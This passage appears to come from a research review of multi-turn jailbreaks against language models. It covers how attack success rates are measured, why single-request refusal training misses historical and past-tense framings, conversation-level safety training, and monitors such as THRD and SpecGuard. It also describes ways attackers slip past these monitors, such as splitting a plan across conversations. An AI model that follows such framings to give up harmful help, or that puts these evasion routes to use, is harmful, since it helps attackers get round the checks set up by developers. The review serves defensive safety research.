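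A model can stop refusing without producing anything dangerous. In 2024, Souly and colleagues published StrongREJECT, a benchmark whose title refers to "empty jailbreaks". Its judge scores the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 1, which allows finer distinctions than searching for refusal phrases. Later work on accuracy, such as the step-by-step check by Wu and colleagues, applies a stricter standard.

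Usefulness is much harder to establish. Researchers would have to give one group of people the model's answer and another group only a search engine, then compare how well each group does on a harmless substitute task. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Russinovich and colleagues did this. The accuracy check by Wu and colleagues cannot replace this comparison, because it confirms each claim using web search results. An answer that passes probably contains little that a search would miss, although the model may save an attacker the work of finding and organizing the facts.

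#### Categories that include legitimate advice

The standard also depends on what researchers call harmful. Several of TombRaider's twelve categories cover things people ask about for good reasons. The definition of financial advice includes guidance that is merely "specific and specialised". The category for government decisions covers "information or recommendations relevant to government decision-making", which would include a comparison of two flood barriers. The definition of legal opinion is narrower, since it mentions unethical behaviour and loopholes, but it could still cover an explanation of how to lawfully reduce a tax bill.

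TombRaider reached a 100% success rate within five rounds in all three categories on all six models. Without the individual replies, readers cannot tell how many of the replies counted as successes were dangerous and how many were answers that a bank, a law firm or a civil servant might give.

The categories of financial advice, health, legal opinion, government decisions and political lobbying do not account for the high averages. Without them, the five-round average for Llama 3.2 would fall from 94.1% to 89.9%, and the other five models would all average 100%. The remaining categories, such as fraud and malware, are more clearly harmful, but it is unclear how strictly the annotators judged the replies in them.

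Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem in the 160 requests they took from the earlier comparison of jailbreaks. Each request was meant to break the usage policies of major AI companies, but one asks how the subscription model of adult websites works. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one. They considered seven borderline and two clearly permissible. In the original comparison, between 31% and 52% of all 160 requests succeeded without modification, depending on the model, and the rate was 80% or more in some categories. Part of what looked like weak safety training was therefore models answering acceptable questions.

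### Errors by the judge

Even with a clear standard, a judge makes mistakes. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. For single attempts, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. On the first model, the judge accepts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, it accepts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks much less safe, although the only difference is in the judge's errors.

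Something similar may have happened with two Claude models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, reversing their order.

Different kinds of judge often disagree. *PandaGuard* (2025) compared a rule-based judge with three language-model judges and found a Cohen's kappa between 0.071 and 0.126, barely better than chance. The language models agreed moderately with one another. *MultiBreak* compared two automatic judges with human labels on multi-turn attacks. The GPT judge rarely labeled harmless answers as harmful, but it agreed less with the human labels overall than Llama Guard, a model built for safety checks. Llama Guard caught more of the harmful answers but flagged many harmless ones.

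The style of an answer also affects whether a judge recognises it as harmful. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing features such as the style of answers in a dataset could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by as much as 24 percentage points. This is a particular worry for historical attacks, because the target may answer in the tone of an encyclopaedia. However, the 24-point figure is a maximum and does not show how often judges miss harmful answers about history.

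Russinovich and colleagues ran into a different error. Their GPT-4 judge sometimes found that an answer fulfilled the harmful task but did not label it a success, on the ground that doing so would break its safety rules. They added a second GPT-4 judge to review the first one's reasoning and overturn such verdicts, then checked the highest-scoring answers by hand. They report that the second judge also makes mistakes, though far fewer. GPT-4 was the attacker, the judge and, in the main comparison, the target. This is a further reason for caution, because language models can favour their own output when used as judges.

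#### Retries multiply false positives

When an attacker gets many tries, the judge has many chances to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. In the original Crescendo tests, a task could produce up to 100 answers, from ten attempts of ten rounds each. Even if the target never gave a harmful answer, a judge with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors would report a success on about 63% of tasks with 100 answers, since $1-0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. The real figure would be lower, because the judge's errors on similar answers are not independent and many conversations end early.

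*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses human labels for 6,642 answers from four open-weight models under five attacks to examine how judges' errors affect measured success rates. One attack, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 variants of a request with random changes to the characters and keeps the answer that a judge considers most harmful. According to the study, Best-of-N succeeds more because of the judge's false positives than because of real weaknesses in the models. The study proposes correcting a reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of answers flagged as harmful that people also consider harmful.

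The study tested four other judges on 2,746 of the answers, half of which people had labelled harmful, and found them on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. This result applies only to difficult answers, because people labelled only answers that StrongREJECT's judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. The difficult answers also determine whether an attack has a high or a low success rate.

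The study reports 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the full set and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but these percentages are reversed relative to the counts. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped, since the number of answers also falls as the human harm score rises. If so, people judged nearly four in five of the flagged answers harmless.

Human labels do not establish whether an answer is dangerous. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers rated the model's willingness to comply from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the study counts scores of 3 or more as harmful. Malware that would not run could therefore still get a 5. A success rate corrected with these labels measures how often the model cooperated, not how often it gave accurate help.

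### TombRaider's trials and annotators

Ding and colleagues do not report how many attempts they made in each category, so the numbers here are inferred from the percentages. In ten of the twelve categories, they probably made 15 attempts, because every rate is a multiple of one fifteenth, allowing for rounding. For example, 46.7% is 7 out of 15 and 93.3% is 14 out of 15. Thirty attempts could also produce a rate of 93.3%, but they would probably have produced some odd counts too, such as 29 out of 30, and these categories contain none. The rates for illegal activity, such as 61.9% and 76.2%, fit 21 attempts, and a rate of 10.0% for political lobbying fits 30.

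With 15 attempts, even a perfect score leaves considerable uncertainty. The lower end of an exact 95% confidence interval is the success probability p at which 15 successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$p^{15} = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.78.$$

A category with a reported success rate of 100% could have a true rate as low as about 78%. For Llama 3.2 on physical harm, 8 successes out of 15 give an interval from about 27% to 79%. Small differences between categories or models mean very little in samples this small.

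Low rates are equally uncertain. The attack success rate on DeepSeek-v3 was 0% for illegal activity after three rounds. That would be 0 out of 21, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 independent trials without a harmful answer.

The totals are more reliable. If the inferred numbers are right, each model faced about 201 attempts, and 201 successes in a row would put the lower limit on the success rate at about 98%. That calculation assumes the attempts were independent. If several used the same keyword or led to the same historical figure, they provide less information than the same number of independent attempts would.

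#### The agreement between annotators

The kappa of 0.85 for TombRaider's two annotators compares their observed share of agreement, $P_o$, with the share expected by chance, $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

The correction for chance matters when nearly all the labels are the same. Suppose that two annotators agree on 96% of replies and that each calls 90% of them harmful. If they assigned their labels at random in these proportions, both would say "harmful" 81% of the time and both would say "harmless" 1% of the time, so $P_e$ = 0.82. Then

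$$\kappa = \frac{0.96-0.82}{1-0.82} \approx 0.78.$$

An agreement of 96% sounds almost perfect, but the annotators achieved only 78% of the possible improvement over chance.

The appendix to the TombRaider paper prints the formula for kappa with $1-P_o$ in the denominator. In the example, that would give 3.5, although kappa can never exceed 1. This is probably a misprint, since standard statistical software uses the correct formula. If the team used the printed version, its figure of 0.85 would correspond to a true kappa of about 0.46.

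Even a kappa of 0.85 only means that the two annotators mostly agreed on what counted as success. As members of the project, they knew the attack's purpose and may have shared a generous idea of success. Ding and colleagues do not report that anyone outside the team labelled a sample, or that the annotators did not know which attack had produced each reply. If the team kept its records, outside annotators with a written definition of useful harm could check the published rates without running new conversations.

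### Comparing rates across papers

PAIR has a success rate of 8.6% on GPT-4o in the TombRaider paper and 40% on GPT-4 in the Crescendo paper. These rates are not directly comparable because the papers tested different models and used different methods. The Crescendo paper used 50 AdvBench tasks, with GPT-4 as both attacker and judge. The TombRaider paper used its own categories and human annotators, and may have run a weaker version of PAIR. The Crescendo paper also reports a second figure of 76%, which is the share of tasks on which PAIR succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

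Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, which requires the same definition of success, number of tries and kind of goal. Each rate must also measure its quantity accurately. The two PAIR figures meet neither condition. For the same reasons, TombRaider's 98.9% on GPT-4o and Crescendo's 56.2% on GPT-4 do not show that TombRaider is the stronger attack.

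Comparisons within one paper are safer. Russinovich and colleagues gave Crescendo and PAIR the same tasks, attacker model and judges, so the gap between their success rates (56.2% and 40%) is more reliable. It could still be misleading if the GPT-4 judges make more mistakes on one attack's answers than on the other's. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that studies report the judge's error rates separately for each target and each attack.

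A high success rate can also be a poor guide to which model is safer. Kaur compares $q_1$, the probability that a test gets harmful output from a model with elevated risk, with $q_0$, the probability that it does so from a model with acceptable risk. When n independent trials all fail to get harmful output, the evidence in favour of acceptable risk, in bits, is

$$n\,\left|\log_2 \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|.$$

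If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against risky models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones, a single failure multiplies the odds that a model's risk is acceptable rather than elevated by nine, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. If the attack succeeds 90% of the time against both, neither a failure nor a success provides any evidence, because both kinds of model produce each result equally often.

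TombRaider's success rates after five rounds are so high on all six models that they hardly distinguish one model from another. The rates after three rounds vary far more, so they are much better for comparing the models.

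## Why refusal training on single requests does not cover conversations

A common explanation for multi-turn jailbreaks is that refusal training covers too few kinds of input. The argument has four premises.

1. Refusal training changes when a model answers, and leaves most of its knowledge in place.
2. A model learns to refuse from examples, so it refuses most reliably when a request resembles them.
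3. Most of the examples are single, openly harmful requests.
4. A late message in an innocent-looking conversation does not resemble those requests.

If all four are true, a model can refuse a plain request every time and still give the same content at the end of a conversation about history.

The premise about the training examples is the hardest to check because most commercial developers do not publish their data, whereas experiments can test the other premises more directly. Li, Han and colleagues write in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) that refusal training frequently uses short, single-turn conversations, but they cite only one public dataset for this. Developers may well have added more multi-turn conversations since.

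### Harmful requests in the past tense

Researchers can study whether refusal depends on resemblance to the training examples without using conversations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each one as a single-message question about what people did in the past. Each target model received up to 20 rewordings of each request, and one reply that GPT-4 judged unsafe counted as success. The rates in the table are therefore the share of requests for which at least one rewording succeeded.

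| Target | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

The rate also increased on every model under two other judges, though often by less. Under a judge based on Llama-3 70B, the past-tense rate was 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

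Extra tries explain only part of the effect. On GPT-4o, the first rewording succeeded for 57% of the requests. If all the requests had been equally easy to reword, 20 tries at that rate would have succeeded for practically every one, but 12 of the 100 never succeeded. Across most models, the attack worked almost every time on hacking, fraud and economic harm, and less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think that requests in the second group contain more words that mark them as harmful. Similarly, in the Crescendo experiment on swearing, Llama 2 went back to refusing when the swear word was named.

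The results also support the premise that refusal training leaves knowledge in place. GPT-4o refused nearly all the direct requests but answered most of the reworded ones, so the training had not removed whatever it drew on to answer them. GPT-4 judged the answers and was instructed to consider accuracy, but the paper reports no separate check that they were correct.

R2D2's developers had trained it against GCG's optimised strings, but putting requests in the past tense still worked on 98 of them. GPT-4o shows the same pattern. GCG strings prepared on another model succeeded on only 1% of the requests, while a change of tense, which needs no optimisation, worked on most of them. Developers had apparently blocked one known attack without protecting the model against a much simpler one.

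Resemblance cannot simply mean similar wording, because earlier research cited by Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that safety training in English carries over to other languages, where hardly any of the words are the same. They suggest, but did not measure, that models represent a concept in much the same way in every language but represent past and present differently.

Future-tense requests were less effective than past-tense ones on every model, but more effective than direct requests. This may be because the refusal training examples include more hypothetical or future-tense requests, or because models treat questions about the past as more innocent. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Readers cannot check how GPT-3.5 Turbo was told to produce the future-tense versions, because the paper prints the past-tense instructions where the future-tense ones should be.

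#### Repairing the gap with more examples

If missing examples cause the weakness, adding them should fix it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They mixed in different amounts of ordinary conversation, from roughly 900 to 19,300 examples. They measured over-refusal with 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

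| Refusals in the added data | Past-tense attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The repair worked on requests the model had not seen in training, which is good evidence for the coverage argument. But of the mixtures that stopped the attack completely, even the one with the least over-refusal made the model refuse more than a fifth of the harmless requests. The paper reports no separate test on harmless questions about the past, which are most at risk because the model had just learned to refuse several hundred questions in that form. A model that refused every past-tense question would still pass the attack test, even though it could not answer a historian's harmless questions.

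#### What needs no conversation

Models are therefore partly vulnerable to historical framing even in a single message. One of Crescendo's published examples ends by asking how people made a weapon at the time, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that this step alone is often enough. The same may be true of TombRaider, which Ding and colleagues never compared with a single historical question. Later tests by Said and Sani, which also used single messages, suggest that the weakness remained in models released in late 2025.

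As with Said and Sani's prompts, however, some of the sample rewordings given to GPT-3.5 Turbo refer to the very recent past, the 2020s, so the answers need no updating. If an answer described an obsolete method, the attacker would still have to ask further questions to learn a current one.

### Defences that worked on single messages

In August 2024, when few automated multi-turn attacks were available, Li and colleagues asked experienced human testers to attack four defences built on Llama-3-8B. These included circuit breakers, which act on the model's internal representations, and DERTA, which trains a model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer. The testers had 30 minutes for each of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench and could use as many turns as they liked. Up to three people tried each request, and human reviewers and GPT-4o checked the successes.

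For comparison, the team ran six automated attacks that use a single message, and counted a request as a success if any of the six worked. On the three defences with open models, the human success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than this combined rate. On the fourth, a closed model called CYGNET, people succeeded on 70.4% of the requests. Its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks, though under different conditions. The team published its successful attacks, which comprise 537 conversations and 2,912 messages, and later researchers have used them to test detectors.

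The study was an important warning about how researchers tested defences, but it does not isolate the effect of using multiple turns. The human and automated attacks also differed in who wrote the messages and how much time the attackers had. About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn, but the testers had no reason to look for a one-message version. Li and colleagues advise caution about the comparison and suggest limiting testers to one message in future work. Their testers also found that openly asking for harmful content worked against all four defences, which we would not expect from the coverage argument.

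Bullwinkel and colleagues later tested circuit breakers with an automated version of Crescendo. They aimed for 20 attacks on each of ten harmful goals, with up to ten turns and ten withdrawn messages per attack. Crescendo succeeded in 64.2% of attempts on the standard Llama-3-8B and 54.2% on the version with circuit breakers, a reduction of only about a sixth. By contrast, the developers of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-message attacks absent from the model's training.

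The results varied widely by goal. Circuit breakers cut the attack's success rate for a petrol bomb manual from 55.6% to 7.1%, but had almost no effect on a request for a drug recipe. On a request about modifying firearms, the attack succeeded more often against the protected model (62.5%) than the standard one (52.9%). The samples are small. Fewer than 20 attempts must have counted for many goals, because most of the rates are not multiples of 5%. The automatic judge's verdicts also sometimes differed from the team's own standard of success.

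The coverage problem also affects circuit breakers, a defense that acts on a model's internal representations. Like refusal training, circuit breakers were trained on single exchanges. They did not help much against multi-turn jailbreaks, because a gradual conversation had moved the representations closer to those that harmless exchanges produce.

### Whether the last message looks harmless

Evidence is mixed on whether a late message looks innocent. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) applied a detector built for single prompts to 149 successful Crescendo conversations. When the detector scored the user's messages one at a time, it did no better than chance at telling these conversations from ordinary ones.

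Other attacks end with much more openly harmful messages. *Not All Turns Matter* trained an attacker by reinforcement learning and used a safety classifier to label each of its messages on its own. In successful attacks, most of the opening messages were safe. By the fifth turn, the targets were still answering even though the classifier labelled 80% of the messages unsafe for Qwen2.5-7B, 47% for Llama 3.1 8B and 46% for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

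A more defensible version of the premise is that the input as a whole is unfamiliar to the model. If the training examples are mostly single requests, the model will rarely have been trained to refuse an openly harmful message that follows four friendly exchanges. An experiment in *Not All Turns Matter* supports this version. The researchers took successful attacks, replaced one earlier exchange with a note that a round of dialogue was missing, and had the target model answer the same final message again. The new answer was safe for 47.1% of the exchanges they replaced.

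The last message stayed the same, so the history must have affected many of the answers. The method is only approximate, as the paper acknowledges, because exchanges interact and an odd gap in a conversation can change the reply.

#### When training on single requests carries over

Training on single requests can still protect a model in conversations, and *TRACE* (Li, Li et al., 2026) derives conditions under which it does. The paper also proves that a good score on single requests does not guarantee this protection by itself, since two models can have the same training loss although one gives an unsafe reply at every turn and the other never does.

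Let Q(c) be the probability that a model's next token is unsafe in context c, a point in a conversation, and let c̄ be a single-request training context with the same harmful intent. Suppose that training reduces Q at c̄ by a factor of at least $e^{\Delta}$. Suppose also that moving between the two contexts raises Q by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, from c̄ to c in the new model and from c to c̄ in the old one. Then

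$$Q_{\text{new}}(c) \le e^{\varepsilon} Q_{\text{new}}(\bar c) \le e^{\varepsilon-\Delta} Q_{\text{old}}(\bar c) \le e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta} Q_{\text{old}}(c).$$

For example, suppose training makes unsafe tokens 20 times less likely after a single request. If each of the two changes of context alters their likelihood by at most a factor of two, the risk in the conversation falls at least fivefold. If each change can alter it by a factor of five, no reduction is guaranteed, because 5 × 5 is more than 20. The coverage argument is that gradual conversations make ε large.

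The team used these ideas to design a training method that needs only single requests. Across five open models and seven multi-turn attacks, the team reports an average attack success rate of 29.0%, compared with 52.8% for earlier methods. Better use of single requests can close a good part of the gap, although more than a quarter of the attacks still worked.

### Training on whole conversations

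The more direct remedy is to put conversations into the training data. In preference training, each example then consists of a context c, a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, and the developers minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid c)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid c)}\right)\right].$$

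Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before training, σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The formula is the same as for single requests, except that c now contains every earlier turn as well as the latest message, so the model is trained to refuse, or answer carefully, in the middle of a conversation.

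Developers then have to decide which turns to correct. If they correct only the final harmful answer, the model may keep supplying the material that leads up to it. If they teach it to refuse every turn of a successful attack, it will learn to refuse ordinary questions, because most attacks begin with them.

*MUSE* (2025) searches through many possible attack conversations and collects the turns where the attack succeeded, along with earlier turns from which the search often reached a harmful answer. For each turn, the model reviews its reply and writes a safer one. SafeMT, a dataset of conversations from ActorAttack, uses a simpler method, supervised examples that teach the model to refuse at the first turn where it would start to produce harmful content.

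*Not All Turns Matter* identifies the turns that contributed to a jailbreak by removing exchanges as described above. Its trained attacker succeeded on 4,464 of 5,000 harmful requests, and the removal test showed that those successes depended on 2,528 earlier turns. The researchers divided the turns by whether the target's reply was already harmful. The reply was harmless but helped the attack in 2,248 turns, and was harmful in 4,777, including the final ones. They had a model rewrite the replies and used the rewritten versions as the preferred ones. The model replaced harmful replies with refusals that offered a safe alternative, and kept harmless replies as answers but narrowed their scope and added a warning about misuse.

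The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B after each kind of training. The last column covers single-message jailbreaks from the WildGuardTest test set.

| Added training | ActorAttack | MUSE's attack | Trained attacker | Single-message jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 51.6% | 87.8% | 36.4% |
| SafeMT | 3.1% | 9.4% | 28.3% | 41.8% |
| MUSE | 30.8% | 6.3% | 50.9% | 13.4% |
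| Blamed turns, harmful replies only | 17.6% | 1.3% | 10.1% | 8.0% |
| Blamed turns, both groups | 15.7% | 1.9% | 9.4% | 7.7% |

Every kind of training on conversations greatly reduced the average success rate of the three multi-turn attacks. Training on both groups of blamed turns cut it from 62.2% to 9.0%. The paper gives 58.6% for the untrained model, but that figure does not match its own columns. These results strongly support the view that the gap lies in the data rather than in refusal training itself.

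Training on conversations also has a coverage problem. SafeMT and MUSE each worked best against the attack that supplied their training data, and the trained attacker still succeeded about 51% of the time after MUSE's training. SafeMT also made the model slightly more vulnerable to single-message jailbreaks. Training on the blamed turns gave broader protection, because the turns came from one attack but also worked well against the other two. The paper does not report retraining the attacker against the defended model, which would be a stricter test.

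The contribution of the early turns is much less certain. According to the paper, they let the model intervene before a conversation becomes harmful, but adding them lowered the average success rate only from 9.6% to 9.0%. If each attack used the 159 HarmBench requests from the paper's other tests, successes fell from 46 to 43 out of 477. Nearly all of the benefit came from correcting replies that were already harmful.

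It is unknown how much defending against multi-turn attacks increases over-refusal. *Not All Turns Matter* claims to avoid unnecessary refusals, but it tested only general knowledge, school mathematics and graduate-level science. The scores hardly changed, apart from a fall in mathematics from 86.5% to 84.5%. None of these tests includes questions that resemble harmful requests, so a model could refuse every question about the history of poisons and still get the same scores. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) found signs of over-refusal in models that handle images as well as text. Health and financial advice with no refusals made up 40% of the dataset it used to teach refusals.

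Deciding what to reward is also difficult. *ShallowDefend* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning on conversations often relies on a harmfulness classifier to score replies. The model then learns the classifier's mistakes, and may find replies that score well without being safe. If researchers evaluate the result with a similar classifier, they will miss the same errors. The paper instead has the model commit to a decision about the conversation, and rewards the model when that decision matches a known label. Its tests replay fixed attack scripts, so they do not show how well the method would work against an attacker who adapts.

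### Safe partial answers

A model can answer part of a question instead of answering in full or refusing. Suppose a user asks how a famous art forger fooled museums. The model could recount the case, explain why the experts believed him and describe the tests that exposed him, but leave out a working procedure for ageing a canvas. That would give a student most of what they wanted while giving little help to a would-be forger.

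*Not All Turns Matter* applies this idea in its rewritten replies to harmless but useful turns. Under its instructions, a reply should stay helpful, favor prevention and education over practical detail, and make clear what the information is for. It should refuse only if the current question itself requires a refusal.

This approach suits historical conversations because the early questions are usually legitimate. The model that wrote the training replies was given the attacker's true goal, but a deployed model has only the conversation, and a student's first three questions about forgery may be identical to an attacker's. The deployed model will then respond to both in the same way, and a slightly narrower answer hinders the student much less than a refusal does.

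But a partial answer still gives the attacker something to build on. Someone using Crescendo could collect several safe-looking pieces and combine them. Another reason for doubt is that the early turns, where the model gave partial answers, had little effect in the results above. Those experiments did not compare partial answers with refusals on the same turns, so it is unclear which would have protected the model better.

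Success rates can also understate the benefit. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, the past-tense attack succeeded on 78% and 84% of the requests according to GPT-4. But many of the answers were less useful to an attacker than those rates suggest, because some gave general advice on writing an article instead of the harmful article itself, and others left out the details of a procedure. A judge that gives only a yes or no may count such an answer as a complete failure of safety training, even when the model has withheld the dangerous part.

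## Defences that read the whole conversation

A developer can place a monitor between the model and the user instead of retraining the model. The monitor is a program, often another language model, that reads the conversation and can block a message or a reply. It can detect an attack only if the text it receives contains evidence of one.

In their systematic review of multi-turn attacks, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues distinguish three scopes of monitoring. A turn-level monitor inspects only the current message, the reply or their immediate context. A session-level monitor has the full history of one conversation. A cross-session monitor links several conversations and analyses them together.

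Detecting a gradual historical jailbreak usually requires reading the whole session. For example, a user might ask about a famous art forger, then about how he aged his canvases, and then "Would that still work?" The last message means almost nothing on its own. Reading the model's reply as well helps if it contains a complete recipe, but a reply such as "Yes, though he would need a different varnish today" may be just as hard to interpret without the earlier messages.

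An attacker can also ask about the forger in one conversation, modern varnishes in another and gallery paperwork in a third, then put the answers together. Each conversation could look like a student's, so only a cross-session monitor could detect the plan. The provider would have to keep and compare each person's conversations, which would reduce privacy, and an attacker with several accounts might still avoid detection. Detecting TombRaider or Crescendo doesn't require cross-session monitoring, because each attack can run entirely in one conversation. Four defences from 2026, THRD, SpecGuard, TurnGate and TRACE, work within a single session.

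### Adding up risk over the turns

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, built a monitor from prompts to a language model, with no extra training. At each turn i, the model rates the risk of the latest message, $R_i$, from 1 to 5. It also reads the history and decides whether the user is working towards something harmful. At some turns it makes a third judgement, on whether the target's reply could help someone do harm later. The software combines these into a score:

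$$F_i = R_i + \left(1-\frac{R_i-1}{4}\right)\sqrt{\alpha H_{i-1}^2 + \beta E_{i-1}^2}.$$

H is a fixed positive number if the history looked unsafe at the previous turn, and 0 if it did not. E works the same way for the previous reply, and α and β are weights. The bracket shrinks as $R_i$ grows, so the history counts most when the latest message looks mild and not at all when that message scores 5. If the score has not fallen over three consecutive turns, the software adds a small penalty. The target answers normally up to a score of 2.0, answers under extra safety instructions up to 3.5, and refuses above that.

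Suppose, with invented weights, that the square root equals 2 when both earlier judgements were unfavourable, and that the penalty is 0.5. A message rated 2 gets a normal answer at the start of a conversation. After an unfavourable history, the same message scores 2 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5 and gets a restricted answer. Adding the penalty raises the score to 4.0, and the model refuses.

Ma and colleagues tested THRD on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B against X-Teaming and Tempest, an attack that explores many branches of a conversation. The attacks succeeded on 73% to 100% of requests without a defence and on 0.2% to 4.0% with THRD. For Llama 3 under X-Teaming, rating only the latest message cut the success rate from 86.7% to 33.3%, and the full THRD system cut it to 1.6%. This is good evidence that a session-level monitor can stop attacks that a turn-level one misses.

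The order of the earlier turns seems to matter much less than their content. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the history in Tempest attacks, the success rate rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen2.5 and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama 3. They take this as confirmation that THRD uses the order, but the effect is tiny. X-Teaming would have been a better test, because the history made a large difference there, whereas a rival defence held Tempest to about 3% by checking each turn separately.

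THRD can refuse a message before the target model answers it, but it checks each reply only after sending it. If a message looks mild enough to pass, a reply that gives away everything at once still reaches the attacker. After one refusal, THRD refuses every later message in the conversation. Removing this rule raised X-Teaming's success rate from 1.6% to 5.2%, so the rule stops some attacks. But a wrongly suspected student would have to start a new conversation, and an attacker can do the same to get rid of the incriminating history. The checks are also slow, taking about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen2.5 and 22 with Llama 3 on a single graphics card.

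### Checking the order of events

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, replaced the risk score with explicit rules. Pattern-matching software looks for 15 kinds of fact in each turn. Six concern the user's message, such as a harmful objective or a request to continue. Seven concern the reply, such as procedural detail or an effective refusal, and two summarise the history. Ten rules then define forbidden combinations of these facts, four within one turn and six across two consecutive turns. One of them is

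$$\mathbf{F}\big(\text{harmful objective} \wedge \mathbf{X}(\text{continuation} \wedge Q)\big),$$

where **F** means "at some turn" and **X** means "at the next turn". Q holds if the reply contains substantive, specific help and is not a refusal. The rule therefore raises an alarm when the user states a harmful aim, asks the model to go on in the next message, and gets real assistance.

None of the ten rules can raise an alarm on the user's messages alone. In live use, the software holds each reply until it has checked the rules, so unlike THRD, it can block a reply because of its content before the user receives it. Each alarm identifies the rule, turns and words that triggered it, so a reviewer can check the decision. The checks took about 14 milliseconds per turn on an Apple M4 processor.

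The team tested SpecGuard on SafeDialBench, a collection of multi-turn jailbreak dialogues. In English, it detected 96.9% of the conversations with an unsafe reply and raised false alarms on 10.7% of the others. In Chinese, the figures were 98.4% and 2.8%. The rules that span two turns added 172 correct alarms and 14 false ones in English. Four guard models that judged each turn separately had false-alarm rates below 2% in English but found fewer than half of the unsafe conversations.

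SpecGuard's rules may be less likely to catch a historical attack. The two rules that the paper explains in detail both require a harmful objective in the user's message, and TombRaider's attacker keeps the aim looking academic for as long as possible. A legitimate history lesson could easily meet the conditions on the reply. For example, a good account of how the Great Train Robbers stopped their train is substantive and describes a specific method. SpecGuard therefore has to rely heavily on the user's wording to tell a historian from an attacker.

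### Finding the reply that completes the plan

TurnGate looks for the point at which the user would have everything needed to do harm. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), a paper on another defence, describes TurnGate as a trained monitor that reads the conversation history and the model's draft reply, and blocks at the earliest turn that would enable harm.

For example, someone who knows the ingredients and oven temperature for a loaf of bread still can't bake it without the quantities. The reply that supplies them completes the recipe, but it may be the dullest in the conversation, so a monitor that looks for suspicious language could easily miss it.

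In a historical attack, a monitor of this kind could allow the account of the old crime and block only the reply that replaces the obsolete part with something that works today. This would suit historians much better than a monitor that reacts to the subject. But the monitor has to estimate what the user already knows. If the user got one piece of the plan from a library book or another conversation, it isn't in the transcript, and the reply that completes the plan may look harmless.

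*Cognitive Firewall* objects to defences that reduce a conversation to one number. It cites an analysis that rejects averaging risk across turns. An average can hide a single risky message, since one message with a risk of 1 and nine with a risk of 0 average only 0.1. The paper's own system checks the user's intent, the context and the consistency of the conversation before the model answers, then checks the answer, and any check can block. This avoids the averaging problem but can produce more false alarms. If each of the four checks wrongly stopped a different 1% of innocent conversations, together they would stop 4%.

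### Teaching the model to consider both readings

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, built the monitoring into the target model. Their method shares only its name with the TRACE that trains on single requests. Before each reply, the model writes an analysis of the conversation so far. It lists any signs of manipulation from a set of 11, which includes academic pretexts, gradual escalation and approaching a goal through a related innocent subject. It then argues for an innocent reading and for a hostile one, and scores each from 1 to 10.

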